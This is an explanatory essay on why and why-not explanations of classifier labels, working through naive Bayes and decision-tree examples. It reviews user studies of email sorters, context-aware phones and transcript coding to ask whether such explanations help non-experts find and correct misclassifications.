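# Why-and-why-not explanations of classifier predictions, and whether they help non-experts find and correct errors

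## What these explanations say, and what it means to find and correct an error

A classifier is a program that assigns each item one label from a fixed set. An email sorter, for example, labels each new message with a proposed folder. It chooses the folder using features, which are properties of the item such as the presence of a particular word, and counts of how often those features appeared in messages that people had already filed. When the sorter makes a mistake, the person best placed to notice is often a non-expert user, someone who has no training in machine learning but knows where the message should have gone.

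A why-and-why-not explanation gives the user reasons for a classifier's label and reasons against it. Researchers have tried such explanations with decision trees, email sorters and, more recently, language models that argue both for and against an answer. An explanation that gives only the reasons for a label can make a wrong label look well supported, and researchers hope that adding the reasons against it will give users grounds to object. This may not help, since a longer explanation also gives users more to misread. Whether it helps depends largely on what the explanation contains and on what researchers count as finding an error.

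### Three questions about one label

Suppose the sorter files a message under Resumes, but the user expected Systems, the folder for mail about the company's computers. She might ask why the message went to Resumes, or why it did not go to Systems. A why-not explanation answers the second question by giving the reasons the classifier did not assign a particular other label. She might also ask what in the message counts against Resumes, with no other folder in mind.

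People, including researchers, easily confuse these questions. Loor and De Tré present a picture of a newswire article as showing the reasons "why and why not" the article belongs to the category "wheat". The size of each word shows its influence, and the type style shows whether it counts for or against "wheat". This is a why explanation with reasons against added. It includes no rival category, so a reader cannot learn from it why the article was not classified as, say, "corn".

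### The arithmetic for one message

The naive Bayes classifier makes the differences easy to see, because its whole calculation is a short multiplication. For each label it multiplies the probabilities of the item's features, as if the features were independent of one another given the label. (Words in real email are not independent, hence "naive".)

A sorter has two folders that hold equal numbers of messages, so both folders are equally likely before the words of a message are considered (the labels have equal priors). A technician writes about a server fault, mentions her experience with the last outage, and says she has attached a log. The message belongs in Systems. The table gives made-up but plausible figures for this message.

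| Feature of the message | Probability given Systems | Probability given Resumes | Ratio | Base-2 logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "server" present | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | +2.585 |
| "experience" present | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −2.000 |
| "attached" present | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.4 | −1.322 |
| "interview" absent | 0.98 | 0.55 | 1.78 | +0.833 |

This calculation leaves out the last row for now. The word "server" is six times as likely in a Systems message as in a Resumes message, so on its own it would put the odds at 6 to 1 for Systems. The other two words reduce those odds to 6 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6 to 1. That gives Resumes a probability of 1/1.6, or 62.5%, so the classifier wrongly chooses Resumes. A one-sided explanation would leave out "server" because it counts against Resumes, even though it is the strongest single piece of evidence in the message.

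Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which Szafron, Greiner and colleagues recommend in *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications* because sums are easier to read. Using base 2, adding one unit doubles the odds. Few people can see at once whether 2 × 32 × 4 × 32 is larger than 8 × 16 × 8 × 16, but it is easy to compare 1 + 5 + 2 + 5 with 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 and see what each term adds. For the technician's message, the sum is 2.585 − 2.000 − 1.322 = −0.737, and 2 to the power −0.737 is 0.6, the same as the product.

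Statisticians call each of these logarithms a weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, build an explanation method on it:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence | label) ÷ P(evidence | alternative) ]

A positive weight favours the label over the alternative, and a negative weight counts against it. The sum of the weights and the logarithm of the prior odds is the logarithm of the final odds. The prior alone can change the predicted label. If Systems held twice as many messages as Resumes, the odds of 0.6 would become 1.2, and the classifier would choose Systems with a probability of about 55%, even though the message had not changed. A list of words cannot account for that, so an accurate explanation has to show the prior. People may still find it hard to understand. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed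 ten machine-learning practitioners who had used their tool, some struggled with prior probabilities.

Correct labels also commonly have reasons against them. For example, Szafron and colleagues' classifier labelled one protein "transport and binding proteins" with probability 0.774, against 0.188 for the runner-up, "cellular processes". One feature counted against the winning label by 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, while another favoured it by 2.7. Only the total determines the label, so a user who treats every reason against it as a sign of error will overturn many correct labels.

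### Evidence from what is missing

The last row is for the word "interview", which appears in 2% of Systems messages and 45% of Resumes messages. The technician did not use it. The probability of its absence is 0.98 in Systems and 0.55 in Resumes, a ratio of about 1.78. This raises the odds of Systems from 0.6 to 1.07, so the classifier picks Systems, with a probability of about 52%. In base-2 logarithms, −0.737 + 0.833 = +0.096.

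An absent feature has changed the label from Resumes to Systems. A designer might prefer a simpler explanation that lists only words the message contains. The user would then see two words for Resumes and one for Systems. Each item would be correct, but the total would favour Resumes even though the label is Systems.

Only some naive Bayes classifiers count a word's absence as evidence. A textbook section, *The Bernoulli model* (2008), describes two versions. The Bernoulli version records whether each vocabulary word appears in the document, and multiplies in a probability for each missing word. The multinomial version counts how many times each word occurs and leaves missing words out of the calculation. Because the Bernoulli version ignores repetition, it can misclassify long documents. For example, it may assign a whole book to the class "China" because of a single mention of China.

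Complete explanations of the Bernoulli version's predictions are too long, because it also uses the words a message lacks. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an email sorter with a vocabulary of roughly 6,000 words, and any one message lacks nearly all of them. A complete explanation of one label would therefore consist mostly of words the user cannot find in the message.

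### Where the answers coincide and where they part

With only two folders, one set of ratios is enough to answer every question the user might ask, because whatever favours Resumes counts equally against Systems. "Experience" and "attached" explain both why the classifier chose Resumes and why it didn't choose Systems, while "server" counts against Resumes and for Systems.

This no longer holds when there is a third folder. Suppose Bankruptcy has as many messages as each of the others, most of them from lawyers, and "attached" appears in 90% of all its messages. The word still favours Resumes over Systems, by 0.50 to 0.20. But it counts slightly against Resumes when the comparison is with both other folders, because its average probability across Systems and Bankruptcy is 0.55. So "attached" belongs in a correct answer to "why not Systems?" and also in a correct list of reasons against Resumes.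 A user who saw both displays without being told which comparison each one makes would reasonably conclude that one of them was wrong.

The formula for weight of evidence doesn't specify which alternatives to compare a label with. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) compares each label with all the others combined, to keep the calculation simple. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues doubt that this helps people when there are many labels, since evidence for one disease against a hundred thousand others explains very little. They propose ruling out groups of labels in stages. For instance, an explanation could first give the evidence for viral diseases over bacterial ones, and then the evidence for the disease the classifier chose over the other viral diseases.

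A why explanation can also mislead by not comparing the chosen folder with the others. If "please" appears in 60% of the messages in every folder, it is no reason to choose Resumes. But a display of how common each word is in Resumes would show "please" prominently.

### A question borrowed from programmers

Asking a machine "why" and "why not" comes from tools for debugging ordinary programs. In 2004 Ko and Myers, in *Designing the Whyline*, introduced a debugging tool for Alice, a programming environment for interactive 3D scenes. They had watched programmers at work and found that 68% of their questions were about why something had not happened, and that half of all errors came from false assumptions programmers made while trying to fix an earlier error.

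The Whyline let programmers ask directly why something did or didn't happen in their program. In one session, a woman writing a Pac-Man game expected Pac to shrink when the ghost touched him, but he didn't. From a menu, she chose the question why Pac didn't resize, and got a diagram of only the events that had prevented it. Pac had already eaten the big dot, so the ghost was no longer chasing him. The error was in her assumption, so she didn't need to change the code.

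Five people who used the Whyline completed an average of 3.2 of six tasks in 90 minutes, against 2.25 for four people without it. In six matched situations, debugging with the Whyline took about an eighth as long as debugging without it. The groups were tiny, came from two separate studies and consisted entirely of master's students with some programming experience, and Ko and Myers improved the tool between sessions. It is therefore more believable that the Whyline helps than that it helps by this much. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* describes their later version for Java, which generates its questions from a program's code and execution.

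Other researchers applied why and why-not questions to decision trees, and Kulesza and colleagues applied them to email. In the Pac-Man game, the programmer could point to the particular condition that blocked an action, but in the naive Bayes sum every weight contributes to the label. No single weight is responsible, and changing any one of several would reverse the label.

### Detection, diagnosis and correction

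"Debugging" has a less settled meaning outside ordinary programs. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of work on language-processing systems, note that some researchers use the word for finding the causes of errors, while others require fixing them too. It helps to divide debugging into more steps than these two.

Detection is noticing that a label is wrong. The technician's colleague opens Resumes, finds a message about a server, and sees that it does not belong there. Diagnosis is finding what caused the wrong label, here the weights of "experience" and "attached". Kulesza and colleagues coded their participants' conversations and recorded a diagnosis whenever people believed they had found a specific cause. That is a reasonable way to code conversations, but it does not show that people had found the true cause.

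Correcting an error can mean fixing one label or changing the classifier. The colleague can fix the label by dragging the message to Systems. To change the classifier, she could raise the probability of "attached" in Systems from 0.20 to 0.50. The ratio for that word would become 1, the odds for Systems on the three words in the message would become 6 × 0.25 × 1 = 1.5, and the classifier would choose Systems with a probability of 60%.

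But a system administrator who applies for a job may well write "server", "experience" and "attached" too. Before the change, the sorter that counts only those words correctly put the application in Resumes. Afterwards it puts it in Systems, so fixing one error has created another. This also happens with real users. Kulesza and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, some users' corrections made the predictions worse. To find out whether users have corrected a classifier, it has to be tested on messages they did not touch.

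Understanding is separate from all of these. A user can have a mental model (her own account of how the classifier decides) that is right in every detail and still miss a misfiled message, and many people can spot one without knowing how the classifier works. Trust ratings measure how willing people are to go along with a system, which is good when the label is right and harmful when it is wrong. Satisfaction ratings measure whether they liked the experience. Both ratings can change while performance stays the same. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the system's prediction improved their accuracy, while adding an explanation raised their confidence but did not improve their accuracy further.

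### Scoring right and wrong labels separately

Even accuracy, the share of items that end up with the right label, can mislead. If the sorter has misfiled five of 100 messages, a user who accepts every label scores 95% without finding a single error. A second user correctly refiles four of the five but also moves six messages that were already in the right place. She scores 93%, lower than the user who corrected nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise objects to crediting people who simply comply with an accurate system, and defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

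The remedy is to report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong labels. The first user accepts 100% of both, while the second accepts about 94% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones, which shows her skill at telling them apart. Reporting only the errors caught would also be inadequate, because someone who rejects every label catches them all.

Psychologists have a standard framework for this, signal detection theory. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains that it separates sensitivity, the ability to tell one kind of case from another, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person demands before deciding. An explanation full of reasons against a label might raise sensitivity, or it might only make people more suspicious, so that they reject more labels, both wrong and right. Determining which happened requires measuring both how often people reject wrong labels and how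 often they reject right ones.

The split changes what one concludes from real data. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on a system's predictions when a large language model explained them, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. An exploratory analysis found that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, a pattern called overreliance. Overall accuracy alone did not reveal this.

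Accepting a label does not always mean relying on it. A user who would have chosen Resumes anyway can agree with the sorter's label without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts overreliance only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise calculates acceptance rates only over cases where the person's first decision differs from the advice. Researchers who don't record a first answer can count how many wrong labels people accepted, but not how many of those mistakes the system caused.

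All of these scores also depend on which labels count as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants judged medical images with a classifier's help, and the researchers scored the same responses against different reference labels. They counted 354 cases of overreliance when they treated one grade of image as negative, and 533 when they treated it as positive. The standard is even looser for email. Kulesza and colleagues told their participants that there was no "correct" classification and that they should file messages in whatever way made sense to them, so a misclassification in that study means that the user disagreed with the classifier's choice of folder.

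## A decision tree explained to 211 people

A decision tree labels an item through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, where each answer determines the next test. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) used such trees to compare why explanations directly with why-not explanations. A context-aware system, such as a phone that silences itself in a library, acts on what its sensors detect without waiting for a command. Its users often don't know what it has sensed, let alone what it concluded from that.

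### Two paths through one tree

The paper's example is a system that infers whether someone is exercising. The small tree below is invented to show how the explanations work. It has four paths, each ending in a label.

| Path | First condition | Second condition | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heart rate above 100 | Body temperature above 37.5°C | Exercising |
| B | Heart rate above 100 | Body temperature 37.5°C or lower | Not exercising |
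| C | Heart rate 100 or lower | Pace above 6 km/h | Exercising |
| D | Heart rate 100 or lower | Pace 6 km/h or lower | Not exercising |

A woman has been riding a stationary bicycle for five minutes. Her heart rate is 130, her temperature is still 37.2°C, and her pace is zero because the bicycle doesn't move. These readings lead down path B, so the tree wrongly labels her "not exercising".

A why explanation lists the conditions on the path the item took through the tree. Here, the tree classifies the person as not exercising because their heart rate is above 100 and their body temperature is 37.5°C or lower.

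For a why-not explanation, the algorithm compares the path taken with the most similar path that ends in the other label. Path A differs from path B, the path taken, only in the temperature condition, while path C differs in both temperature and heart rate. The answer to "why not exercising?" is therefore that her body temperature is not above 37.5°C. The explanation leaves out heart rate because paths A and B share that condition.

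Neither explanation contains a reason against the chosen label. The naive Bayes sum for the technician's email did show such a reason, because the weight for "server" favoured the other folder. The conditions on a tree's path have no weights or signs; the item meets all of them, and together they lead to the label. The cyclist's racing heart is the best evidence that she is exercising, yet the why explanation lists it among the conditions behind "not exercising" because the tree tests heart rate first. A careful reader might find that odd and start to doubt the label, but nothing in the explanation would prompt that doubt.

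The path is also only one of several correct answers to "why". With a pace of zero and a temperature of 37.2°C, the cyclist would get the label "not exercising" whatever her heart rate, so pace and temperature make up a second complete reason. Logicians call a set of conditions a sufficient reason if it guarantees the label and would no longer do so with any condition removed. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), computing every sufficient reason for an item's label is typically infeasible, while computing every why-not answer is tractable.

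The small tree shows why a computer can answer "why not" in full more easily than "why". To find the why-not answers, a program can go through the paths that end in "exercising" and note which conditions the cyclist fails on each. She fails the temperature condition on path A, and heart rate and pace on path C. There are never more answers than such paths. The sufficient reasons that answer "why" can combine conditions from all over the tree, as pace and temperature do here, and a large tree allows many more combinations. Lim, Dey and Avrahami's participants, however, had more trouble with "why not" than with "why".

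### Learning from 24 examples

The first experiment had 53 participants and the second had 158. Their task was to learn how a system made its decisions. They first studied 24 examples of its behaviour, and some of them saw an explanation with each example. They then took tests on the system without any explanations, so they could not score well just by reading an explanation off the screen.

In the second experiment, people who had studied why explanations scored 80.0% on the test, those who had studied why-not explanations scored 74.2%, and those who had seen neither scored 61.7%. Why-not explanations raised scores by 12.5 percentage points, about two-thirds of the 18.3-point gain from why explanations.

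The why-not group was worse at stating what they had learned. People in the why group gave an average of 1.19 correct rules, against 0.79 in the why-not group. The why group also gave fewer superfluous rules, meaning conditions that played no part in the decision (0.11 against 0.23). People can get a fair number of test cases right by knowing half the rule and guessing well, and the why-not group seems to have reached its score of 74.2% that way.

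"Why" explanations also increased participants' feelings of trust. This is hard to interpret as a benefit, because the experiment gave them no chance to distrust a wrong label.

### Why the negative wording taught less

Although the two wordings were logically equivalent, the why-not group learned less, probably because they had to turn negative statements into positive ones. For example, a simpler tree might have one test, labelling a person "exercising" if her heart rate is above 100. The why explanation for a runner is that her heart rate is above 100, which is already the rule. The why-not explanation is that the system did not choose "not exercising" because her heart rate is not 100 or lower. Readers can work out the rule from that, but they have to undo the negatives for each of the 24 examples.

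When a tree has more than one test, a why-not explanation can also leave some of them out. The cyclist's explanation mentions only her temperature, the condition that kept her from getting the label she expected. That is useful to someone who wants to know what went wrong this time, but someone trying to learn the whole tree would have to learn about heart rate from other examples.

Lim, Dey and Avrahami argued that people outside the laboratory ask "why not" when a system has failed to do something they expected, so the researchers did not conclude that designers should drop why-not explanations. Their participants were studying an unfamiliar system and had no such expectations, so most of them had no reason to ask the question that the why-not explanation answered.

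Later interviews support their point about when the question comes up. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), people who worked on AI products reported that users ask "why" mostly after something surprising or abnormal, and that the question then often implies "why not the thing I expected?" Several who worked with text said that the usual technique, highlighting the keywords that contributed to a prediction, couldn't explain an error, and one found that it made the error harder to understand. The interviews also showed that the system often has no record of which outcome the user expected. An algorithm that compares two paths needs that outcome to determine where the second path should end. If there are more than two possible labels, as with thirty folders, the user has to say which one she expected.

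The reply is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it. Why-not explanations came second in this study, so the result is weak evidence that they would come first under other conditions.

A more serious limit is that the experiment measured the accuracy of participants' mental models, not their ability to notice a wrong label. Participants learned the system's rule but never had to find a misclassification, and the scoring could not have credited them for finding one, because an answer counted as correct if it matched what the rule would produce. Someone who had learned the exercise tree perfectly would predict "not exercising" from the cyclist's measurements and score a point, even though the cyclist was pedalling hard.

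### What people want to ask

In a companion study from the same year, *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, Lim and Dey examined what information people ask for. They presented scenarios involving four real applications. In one experiment, they collected people's questions and the circumstances in which they arose. In a second, they checked which kinds of information people would want and whether getting it would satisfy them.

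Besides "why" and "why not", people asked what the system had sensed, what else it could have concluded, how certain it was, and what would happen if conditions changed. The answers to some of these questions can reveal errors more directly than any explanation of the rule. For example, if a phone shows its owner's location as "Office" when she is in the library, she can see that it is wrong without knowing how it reached that result.

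That example comes from *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011), a small study whose participants experienced failures themselves, unlike those in the earlier laboratory work. The application, Laksa, shows a person's contacts whether she is available. It determines this by applying rules to six factors, including her location, her movement and the sounds around her. A decision tree infers the movement, and a naive Bayes classifier labels the sound as talk, music or background noise. The user can pick questions from a menu, including "why", "why not" (with a choice of the outcome she expected) and "how to", which lists the conditions under which Laksa would give a particular result.

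Only one of the twelve participants had trained in a computer-related field. Each acted out three to six scenarios around a university campus. In one, the participant squatted to get a book from the bottom shelf of a library, and her phone rang loudly with a call from a coworker. Laksa should have marked her as less available, but it had placed her in a nearby office instead of the library. In another, Laksa had mistaken a friend's conversation in a meeting for music and shown the friend as available. The experimenter described each incident and asked the participant to find out what had happened, so these scenarios tested diagnosis far more than detection.

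Some participants asked "why not" after their expectations had failed, as the 2009 paper predicted. Three of them asked it immediately after noticing that Laksa had the wrong location in the library scenario. Laksa answered with a map on which the circle around their estimated position did not overlap the circle around the library. Others asked "why" first, apparently out of habit, and one said she did so because she wanted to know the reason.

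Many participants asked other questions even when "why not" was what they wanted to know. One expected Laksa to show her as "semi-available" in the library. She asked when that would happen and got three sets of conditions to check by hand, whereas "why not" would have given her only the relevant set. She then saw "Place = Library" among the conditions and thought Laksa had located her correctly, when it was only part of the rule. Lim and Dey suggest that the wording may have discouraged people from using "why not", and one participant complained of the "excessive use of negatives". The same problem probably held back the why-not group in 2009, but here the participants had a reason to ask.

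Laksa explained the sound classifier differently, because naive Bayes has weights that can be shown. It drew a bar for each feature, pointing towards or away from a label. One participant, checking the label "music" when the friend was in fact talking, saw that almost every feature favoured music but that the changes in pitch strongly favoured talk, and she became uncertain about the label. A reason against a wrong label should raise this kind of doubt, but it did so for only one participant. Another found the same kind of chart confusing, partly because he couldn't remember what the icons stood for, and went back to the percentages.

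People liked percentages because they had only one number to read, but percentages could mislead. One man accepted the label "music" because Laksa showed 93% certainty for it, and was confused when the label turned out to be wrong.

Several participants focused on one condition and ignored the rest. In the meeting scenario, one was sure his friend was unavailable because he was at the office. The rule also required Laksa to detect talking, which it had failed to do. Although the explanation correctly showed this condition, the participant kept looking for signs that his friend was busy, and did not find the fault until the experimenter helped him.

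Participants could diagnose the rule correctly and still miss the underlying fault, which in most cases was in the sensing. Those who saw that their availability was wrong could consider adding or changing a rule, and that might well have satisfied them. But if Laksa placed the phone's owner in her office when she was in the library, a new rule about offices would not have corrected her location, and it would have changed what Laksa did on days when she really was in her office.

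Participants with access to the same explanations also reacted differently on learning that poor location sensing had caused the interruption. Three forgave Laksa, because the office and the library were close together and the task was evidently hard. Two judged it more harshly than before, because they wrongly expected a phone to locate them as precisely indoors as GPS does outside.

Lim and Dey describe their results as suggestive. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that "why not" helped anyone find a fault they would otherwise have missed. It gives clearer evidence that people take in little of an explanation. Laksa offered up to nine reasons for a person's availability, and four participants complained that there were too many reasons and sensor readings. One of them suggested a limit of three or four reasons. For movement and sound, most participants looked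 at only one to three features.

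## Explanations on paper: which kinds of information users notice

Laksa's users took in only a few of the reasons it offered them. Researchers can more easily study which reasons people pick out, and which they would have given themselves, before there is any software, because a program accepts only the corrections its designers anticipated. On paper, a person can circle a word, cross out a bad reason or write a better one in the margin. A group based mainly at Oregon State University ran two studies on paper, one with email and one with transcripts.

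### One inbox and three kinds of explanation

For *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues gave printed emails to 13 students who used computers but had no background in computer science. The 122 messages came from one employee of Enron, the American energy company, who had filed them under Personal, Resume, Bankrupt or Enron News. Each student first read 40 of the filed messages to become familiar with the folders. For the next 45 minutes, the researchers gave them new messages one at a time, each with a predicted folder. The students decided whether the prediction was right, refiled the message if necessary and suggested how to improve the classifier, thinking aloud throughout.

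Each message came with one of three kinds of explanation, and every student spent 15 minutes with each kind:

- The rule explanation gave the rule that had determined the folder, followed by the sorter's other rules. One rule sent every message from a particular colleague to Resume. Another sent a message to Personal if it lacked the words "Enron", "process", "term" and "link". Enron News took whatever no other rule matched.
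- The keyword explanation listed up to five words in the message that counted most strongly for the folder, then up to five that counted most strongly against it.
- The similarity explanation showed an earlier message from the same folder, usually the one most like the new message, and highlighted up to five important words that the two had in common.

The rules came from Ripper, a program that learns if-then rules from examples that have already been filed. The keyword and similarity explanations both described a naive Bayes classifier. After each 15-minute block, the students took a short test in which they predicted where the sorter would put a new message. At the end they ranked the three kinds of explanation.

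| Explanation | Sorter behind it | Ranked easiest to understand by | Liked best by | Predicted the folder correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ripper | 9 students | 7 students | Nearly all |
| Keyword | Naive Bayes | 3 students | 3 students | Nearly all |
| Similarity | Naive Bayes | 1 student | 3 students | 4 of 13 |

The similarity explanation did badly although its idea is simple. Students could repeat that a message had gone to a folder because it resembled another one there, but they couldn't predict which messages the sorter would treat as similar. In one example, the sorter put a notice about travel expenses in the Resume folder because it resembled a message about open job requisitions. When the students had to explain why the sorter had chosen a folder, only three came close to a correct answer for the similarity version. For the keyword version, nearly all of them could name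 keywords, including some the sorter had used.

Some students liked the similarity explanation anyway. The researchers had opened it with "Wow!", and several students enjoyed a computer that seemed excited about its decision. One said it seemed the most accurate of the three, although it described naive Bayes, which had labelled 60% of the full set correctly, compared with 75% for Ripper. A designer who relied only on satisfaction ratings would have overrated this explanation.

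Students also judged explanations by whether the words looked relevant to the folder. One called "day", "soon" and "listed" "incredibly arbitrary keywords". The top reason given for putting one chatty message in Personal was the word "ill", apparently "I'll" with the apostrophe removed by the software. Such a word may be good statistical evidence, since people write "I'll" more often to friends than in company announcements. But a reader who sees "ill" listed first could reasonably think the sorter is broken.

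### The words that counted against a folder

The second half of the keyword explanation caused the most trouble. For the chatty message, it stated that the sorter would be more sure of Personal "if the following words were not in the message", then listed "keep", "find", "trader", "book" and "general".

All five words were in the message and counted against the label, just as "server" counted against Resumes in the technician's email. The wording could lead a hurried reader to think the words were missing from the message. To understand the list, the reader had to imagine the message without the word "trader" and realize that the sorter would then have been more confident. One student asked what the second set of words meant. Another read the sentence back as a question and said they really didn't understand what the sorter was doing.

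Stumpf and colleagues report that nobody had anything positive to say about including these words. Yet several of the remarks they quote come from people who seem to have understood them. One student, looking at a keyword explanation, approved of "a good reason why it shouldn't be in Personal". Another wanted the second set of words to have more influence. A third objected that "include" belonged in the first set, which is a specific and usable correction. These few remarks can't show how common such understanding was, but they suggest that the awkward sentence caused much of the dislike, and that users might have responded better to "these words count against Personal". The study didn't try a plainer wording, so its results can't separate dislike of the sentence from dislike of the reasons.

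As a remedy, the researchers considered either dropping the second list or replacing it with words that would have counted against the folder but were missing from the message, since their absence makes the sorter more confident. Either change would have left the explanation one-sided, with reasons to accept the label and none to doubt it. Listing missing words would also have broken one of the study's design principles, that explanations should mention only features the reader can see in the message.

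The rule explanations also used missing words, which seems to have done little harm. The rule for Personal required only that four words be absent, and the students still found rules the easiest explanation to follow. Perhaps people can easily check a condition like "does not contain the word 'Enron'", even if they would find it hard to weigh as evidence. But the researchers did not test rules about missing words separately, and most of the good ratings may have been due to simple rules about who had sent a message.

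### How many wrong folders the students caught

The students disagreed with the sorter on 28% of all messages. This included 22% where they chose the same folder as the employee who had owned the inbox and 6% where they chose a different one. After their corrections, 71–72% of messages were in the folder the employee had chosen, whichever explanation the students saw.

These percentages give a rough estimate of how many errors the students missed. Out of 100 messages, they left 72 where the sorter had put them. If 72 of the 100 were correct at the end, and the students had refiled 22 of those, then about 50 of the labels they left alone were right and about 22 were wrong. By this estimate, they corrected about as many wrong labels as they missed. The estimate is weak evidence, however, because it implies that the sorters were right on only about 56% of the messages the students handled, which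 is lower than either sorter's accuracy on the full set.

The students missed half of the errors, but they were working with someone else's email. The inbox's owner knew things about his correspondents that they couldn't have known, and the researchers suspect that he misfiled some messages himself. People sorting their own email would probably do better. Every student also had an explanation for every message, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped them catch the 22 errors they found or led them to accept the other 22.

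Stumpf and colleagues also worry that errors become harder to spot as a classifier and its explanations improve. They base this on an odd statistical interaction in data from 13 people, in which some students given rule explanations got through fewer messages when more of the labels were accurate. The sample is small, and slow progress doesn't show that the students missed errors. The worry is still plausible, because people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

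### What the students wanted to change

The students made 331 suggestions, and 53% of them were about which features the sorter should use, mostly words to add or drop. Another 12% were about giving a feature more or less weight, and 10% were about reading the text differently, for example by treating forms of the same word alike. Combinations of features made up 5%, and relationships made up 4%, such as filing a reply with the message it answered, or filing a message under Enron News because the company's chairman had written it.

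Much of this advice drew on knowledge the sorter did not have. Of the suggestions, 36% relied on common sense, such as knowing that "qualifications" is a likely word in a message about job applicants, and 15% relied on facts about Enron. The researchers estimated that existing methods could use about half of the suggestions. They did not feed any back into a sorter, so the study shows that people will readily propose corrections, but not whether the corrections would have worked.

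Some complaints were about faults the classifier did not have. One student objected to a similarity explanation that highlighted only the word "points". The classifier had used every word in the message, but the explanation highlighted only words that appeared in both messages and had the highest weights. The student had found a real weakness in the explanation. Any shortened explanation can lead users to misdiagnose the classifier in this way.

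The kind of explanation also influenced the kind of advice people gave. Keyword explanations prompted 69% of the suggestions about weights, and similarity explanations prompted 63% of those about combinations. People who have just read a list of words tend to talk about words. To find out what people would notice unprompted, researchers would need to ask them before showing them any explanation.

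### Nine students and a pretend computer

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, did this with a different kind of text: transcripts from a study of people looking for errors in spreadsheets. Social scientists often divide a transcript into short segments and label each one, a slow job called coding. Each segment in these transcripts had one of four labels: Seeking Information, Information Gained, Information Lost or None.

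The nine participants studied psychology or human-computer interaction. None had experience with machine learning, but five had labelled transcripts before. The researchers told them that a computer had labelled the study's transcripts and asked them to help the computer improve by checking each label, correcting it where necessary and explaining why.

A researcher, not a computer, had labelled the segments, and the team had then changed 30% of the labels at random. For the first 30 minutes, participants worked without explanations. They then told the researchers how they thought the computer made its decisions and what information it ought to use. For the last 20 minutes, they worked on pages with explanations, and afterwards they again described how they thought the computer made its decisions.

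Each explanation gave eight reasons, two for the segment's label and two against each of the three other labels. In the terms used for the email sorter, these were one why explanation and three why-not explanations. None of them was a reason against the segment's own label. The reasons drew on ten types of features and relationships that a learning algorithm could use. For instance, a question mark in one segment might make a certain label more likely for the next.

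The pretence gave the researchers control over which kinds of reasons people saw, but it limits what the study can show about errors. When a real classifier makes a mistake, something in the item usually supports the wrong label, as "experience" and "attached" did in the technician's email. A label changed at random may have no such support, so the error is probably easier to notice than a real one. These errors also have no cause inside a classifier, so participants could detect and correct them but not diagnose them.

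### What people cite when they correct a label

The researchers sorted participants' remarks by the kind of information they used. The paper's text gives the totals for relationships and elimination. The other four totals come from its bar chart, assuming the bars follow the order in which the paper lists the categories.

| Information cited | Number of remarks |
|---|---|
| The segment as a whole | 157 |
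| A combination of words | 98 |
| A relationship between words or segments | 44 |
| A single word | 41 |
| Elimination of the other labels | 34 |
| Punctuation | 12 |

Participants commented on whole segments far more often than on single words. A person reads a sentence, recognises that the speaker is looking for an answer, and gives the whole sentence as the reason. A naive Bayes classifier that works with single words has no feature that corresponds to a whole sentence. When participants did mention words, they more often meant phrases than single words. One singled out "why does" as a sign that the speaker was seeking information, although neither word would reveal much alone.

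This differs sharply from the email study, where combinations made up 5% of the suggestions and changes to the choice of features made up more than half. The texts and the researchers' categories were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the email students were looking at explanations made up largely of single words, whereas these participants made their remarks before seeing any explanation. The keyword lists probably narrowed what the email students thought of saying.

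The 44 remarks about relationships often linked segments to each other, as when one participant asked whether one part continued another. Ordinary naive Bayes can't use such links, and programs that do use them generally look only at adjacent segments, while participants could link segments that were further apart. A program could not try every possible link, any more than it could try every possible phrase, so Kulesza and colleagues saw a reason to let users tell the program which links matter.

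Participants came closest to asking "why not" on their own when they chose a label by elimination. One ruled out seeking information and losing information, and settled on None because the speaker was only looking at something. Elimination is a natural way to choose from a small set of labels, especially one that includes None, which is hard to support with positive evidence. Participants made 34 remarks of this kind, so people do sometimes rule out alternatives without a menu or an explanation to prompt them. But there were only nine participants, and one or two of them could have made many of the 34 remarks.

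When participants cited words, punctuation or segments, they mentioned something that was present about three times as often as something that was absent. They used absence fairly often themselves, but they did not credit the computer with using it.

### What they thought the computer was doing

Before seeing the explanations, participants had mental models of the computer that were much simpler than their own reasoning. Almost all of them thought it looked for single keywords. Almost half thought it also used punctuation, two mentioned combinations of words, and only one thought it used relationships. Nobody thought it counted the absence of a word or a punctuation mark as evidence.

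To someone who believed this, a correct label would look wrong whenever the absence of a word had decided it, as the absence of "interview" did for the technician's email.

After twenty minutes with the printed explanations, seven of the nine participants said that the computer used sequence, meaning that what came before or after a segment affected its label. Five mentioned combinations of words, and five suggested that it worked with probabilities. Kulesza and colleagues contrast this apparent change with an earlier study in which participants kept their first ideas about a system, possibly because they saw contrary evidence too late.

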